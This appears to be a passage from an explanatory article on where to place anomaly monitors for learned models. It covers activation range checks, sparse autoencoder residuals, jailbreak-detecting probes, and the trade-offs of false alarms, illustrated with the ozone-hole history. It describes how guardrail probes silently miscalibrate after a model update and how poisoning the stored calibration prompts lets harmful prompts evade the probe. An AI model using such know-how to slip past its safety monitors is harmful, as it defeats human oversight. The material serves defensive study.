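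In the thermometer example, the loss can be total. Suppose the normal readings are (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the faulty ones are (2,0), (3,1) and (4,2), and each reading is equally likely within its group. A monitor that sees the raw readings can separate the groups perfectly. The model maps both groups to (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), again with equal probability, so the total variation distance between them falls from 1 to 0 and a monitor that sees only the output can do no better than chance.

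The limit applies to the best possible detector, and real detectors usually perform well below it. Processing can help them by removing irrelevant detail, even though it also removes information. The type of detector matters too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies activations that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Linear classifiers failed to recover familiar concepts in new combinations, but sparse coding, which searches for a few concepts that explain each activation, succeeded.

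### Four places to put a monitor

| Position | What it can catch | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Any departure that the sensor recorded | A separate detector to train and run | Flags harmless differences, or finds a strange input easy to model |
| Internal activations | Departures that survive as far as the chosen layer | Little computation, but needs access to the model and new settings after updates | Feature collapse |
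| Output | Impossible or extreme results, such as (10,10) | Very little, and needs no access to the model | Projected anomalies look normal |
| Input–output residual | Whatever the model changed | The input must be kept, and the output must have the same form | Pass-through, or large residuals on harmless detail |

The residual alone also loses information. The inputs (3,1) and (12,10) both leave the residual (1,−1), although only one of them is far outside the trained range.

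A monitor can catch much more when it reads information from one step before the model's output. In the car simulation used to test UNISafe, a detector missed far fewer unsafe states when it read the action as well as the predicted state. Classifiers on a vision model's activations usually detected the fifth leg that the model's answers left out.

### Checking the range of each neuron

In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) describe a way to monitor activations that takes little compute. They run normal examples through a trained network and record the range of values that each neuron produces, usually leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end. A new input's anomaly score is the number of neurons whose values fall outside their recorded ranges.

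With 2,000 neurons and these limits, a normal input puts about 40 neurons out of range on average. In one test, the researchers set the alarm to go off at 200. The network computes the activations anyway, so the check adds almost no time.

The table compares RangeAD with three separate detectors. An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits of the data isolate an input, and Deep SVDD measures an input's distance from a learned centre. The normal inputs are everyday photographs in the first two rows and ordinary city sounds in the third. All figures are AUROCs.

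| Unfamiliar inputs | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions of animals | 98.9% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| Pictures of space | 96.3% | 49.8% | 18.6% | 67.6% |
| Gunshots | 88.0% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

The autoencoder ranked pictures of space as more normal than everyday photographs, probably because dark, smooth images are easy to reconstruct. A detector can therefore have the whole input and still do far worse than chance. The comparison somewhat favours RangeAD on images, because memory limits restricted the autoencoder and Deep SVDD to a tenth of the normal training examples.

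A range check tests one number at a time, so it can miss a strange combination of ordinary values. If two thermometers each normally read between 0 and 4, the pair (3,1) passes. But suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, which stays between 0 and 4 on normal readings. The pair (3,1) gives 5, so a range check on the neuron catches it. A network with many neurons is likely to contain some such combination by chance. This may be why Hinkamp and colleagues found that even untrained networks beat almost all the competing detectors on tables of data, although training improved them further.

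Setting the ranges' limits somewhat beyond the lowest and highest observed values produced the fewest false alarms, but the AUROC on tabular data was only 76%, compared with about 80% for limits slightly inside those values.

### Which layer to monitor

In practice, the best layer to monitor depends on the anomaly. The data-processing inequality alone would suggest that the last layer is always the worst, because a layer can't contain more information about the input than the layers it is computed from.

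Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several layers of an image classifier. Unfamiliar textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, and by the last layer the corrupted photographs largely overlapped with normal ones. Some new kinds of object and artistic renderings of familiar ones stood out most in the last layer. Later layers discard much of the variation in lighting and texture, so new kinds of object are probably easier to detect there.

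One detector averages evidence from several layers. On a vision transformer, its average AUROC for new kinds of image was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. On an older type of network, it led by only 0.3 points. When new classes closely resembled the training classes, it scored 64.3% on that older network, well below the 72.5% achieved by simply using the maximum logit.

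The detector first passes the activations through a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Part of the improvement comes from the additional layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector using raw activations gained even more from them, though its final scores were lower. Karmacharya and colleagues had to train a separate SAE for each layer, which takes a lot of computation.

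### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Researchers use SAEs mainly to make activations readable. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a sparse list *z*, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from it. Training typically minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|,

where a larger λ gives a sparser list. The hope is that each entry in *z* corresponds to one concept, such as "dog" or "legal language", so that a person can read off what the model is representing.

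This adds another step that can project. A person who reads only the list of active concepts cannot see the residual *x* − *x̂*, which researchers call "dark matter". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) collects published estimates of its size. For Claude 3 Sonnet (2024), the SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained. For Gemma 2 9B, extrapolating from SAEs of increasing size suggests that the unexplained share levels off at about 19%.

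The residual is partly predictable from the original activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so a larger SAE is a poor independent check on a smaller one.

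Engels and colleagues used ordinary text, so their results don't show whether the residual contains information about unfamiliar inputs. Several other findings suggest that it does:

- **Rare concepts.** *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The best recovered 43%.
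- **Unfamiliar kinds of text.** In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), SAEs trained on web text left structure in the residual when tested on computer code, especially around blank spaces. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose SAEs left more predictable structure in the residual on clinical text than SAEs trained on such text.
- **New jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on unfamiliar data that included new jailbreaks. Probes on the full activations were nearly perfect. Probes on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse.

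The jailbreak result is the most direct evidence, because both kinds of probe are linear and differ mainly in what the SAE has removed. But probes on full activations are not always dependable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), the accuracy of such probes at recognising answerable questions in unfamiliar datasets varied strongly with small changes in the training examples.

A monitor can also use the residual as a warning. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine it with the surprise of the active concepts:

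*F* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/*s* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the median squared residual during training, and *p*ᵢ is how often concept *i* is active during training. A concept that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one that is active half the time adds nothing.

The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories without typing errors, then tested it on stories with errors. When 20% of the words contained an error, the score distinguished these stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 81.5%, compared with 76.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 57.3% for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. When 80% of the words contained an error, the score's AUROC was 99.9%.

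Typing errors are an easy case, since the model had practically never encountered any. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, a detector based on the number of active concepts distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with only 68% accuracy. A separate classifier, given only the prompts, flagged 48% of the jailbreak attempts. These figures measure different tasks, so they don't show which monitor is better. Suresh and colleagues don't report how much the residual contributes to the combined score's success. The residual evidently carries information about some unfamiliar inputs, but these experiments don't establish that its size alone is a reliable warning sign.

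### Adding a second encoder

Another option is to give the monitor its own encoder, trained separately from the main model. Two monitors that each miss 10% of anomalies will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same anomalies.

Separate training doesn't guarantee independence. A second encoder trained to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks could ignore the same differences between cats and dogs as the first, because its task doesn't require them either. The two face denoisers with nearly identical outputs suggest that even separate data may not be enough if they come from the same source.

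Engineers can reduce the overlap by choosing an encoder trained on a different task and different data. However, no encoder will suit every future anomaly, and running one on every input takes extra compute. A second sensor can help more because it adds information that the first didn't record. If two thermometers disagreed, for example, a third would show which was wrong, while further analysis of the first two could not.

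### When the monitored model changes

A monitor that reads activations depends on the model it was built for. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds.

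The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons on public models, rising in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other comparison it fell by at least half, which makes the monitor more permissive than its operators intended. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in these 11 cases, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed these shifts.

This can happen when an update shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose that harmless prompts have scores on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15%. The harmful prompts' scores also rise by 1.3, so the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

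The remedy is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again with the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. But an attacker who can alter the stored prompts can raise the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very highly, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

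### Why designers often prefer silent repair

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million inputs, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
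| Inputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only about 0.9% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff will spend about 840 hours finding 95 dangerous inputs. This is worthwhile if catching one justifies more than about 106 checks, as it may in a hospital but not in a photo app.

A system that silently repairs its inputs avoids this work and will usually look better in tests. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones, so the test will measure the benefit of cleaner inputs and miss the harm. Designers who choose silent repair may therefore be responding sensibly to the evidence they have.

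False alarms can also cause *alarm fatigue*, the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. If reviewers then dismiss half of the real alarms, the detector's 95% sensitivity falls to 47.5% for the whole system. Uber's designers made a similar adjustment in software when they delayed emergency braking over concerns about false alarms.

*Staged review* reduces reviewers' workload by sending only flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose this second check catches 90% of the dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then receive about 186 alarms instead of 10,094, and 46% of them are real, but the second check misses another nine or ten dangerous inputs. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If a new scanner triggers both checks, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

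A system can also *abstain*, giving no answer when the detector raises an alarm. In this example it would abstain on about 1% of inputs. Abstaining works only if doing nothing is safe or someone else can take over. A moving car may have neither option, and the same problem arises when a system rejects suspicious images instead of purifying them.

When nobody has time to review an input, one compromise is for the system to repair it, carry on, and store the original with a flag. One flag among 10,000 means little, but someone can later look for clusters, such as several hundred flags from the same place in the same month, which may be very important.

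### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, based on data from an instrument on the ground. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Shanklin's early work at the Survey had included checking and correcting all of that instrument's data.

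A NASA satellite was measuring ozone over Antarctica. In the popular story, its software threw out the low values as errors, so NASA missed the ozone hole. In *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Smyth notes that teachers and writers often use the story as a cautionary tale about outliers.

The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as suspect but kept them. According to RealClimate, NASA's team noticed a large increase in flagged points when they began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, months before the British paper, and investigated it. Researchers usually suspect a faulty sensor first in such cases, and they check for one by comparing the satellite's values with measurements from the ground.

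The popular story is right that the system was poorly prepared for such low ozone values. As RealClimate (2017) explains, the calibration relied on the atmosphere staying close to standard profiles, none of which had very low ozone. A large departure from those profiles was therefore hard to interpret, much as an input outside the training distribution is for a learned model.

An earlier episode shows the value of looking at flags together. In *discovering the ozone hole*, a letter in Physics Today, a former programmer on the ozone team recalls plotting where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970–71. The 1978 map showed the failures mostly over Antarctica, and the senior scientists stopped the meeting to puzzle over it. No single failed reading would have raised the question of whether there was already a hole. The map doesn't prove that there was, since a low sun makes such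 measurements noisier.

NASA's software flagged the low ozone values but kept them, so scientists could return to them later. In 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues used satellite data to confirm the ozone hole. If the software had replaced each low value with the closest standard profile, the record would have contained only ordinary ozone levels for those places and dates.
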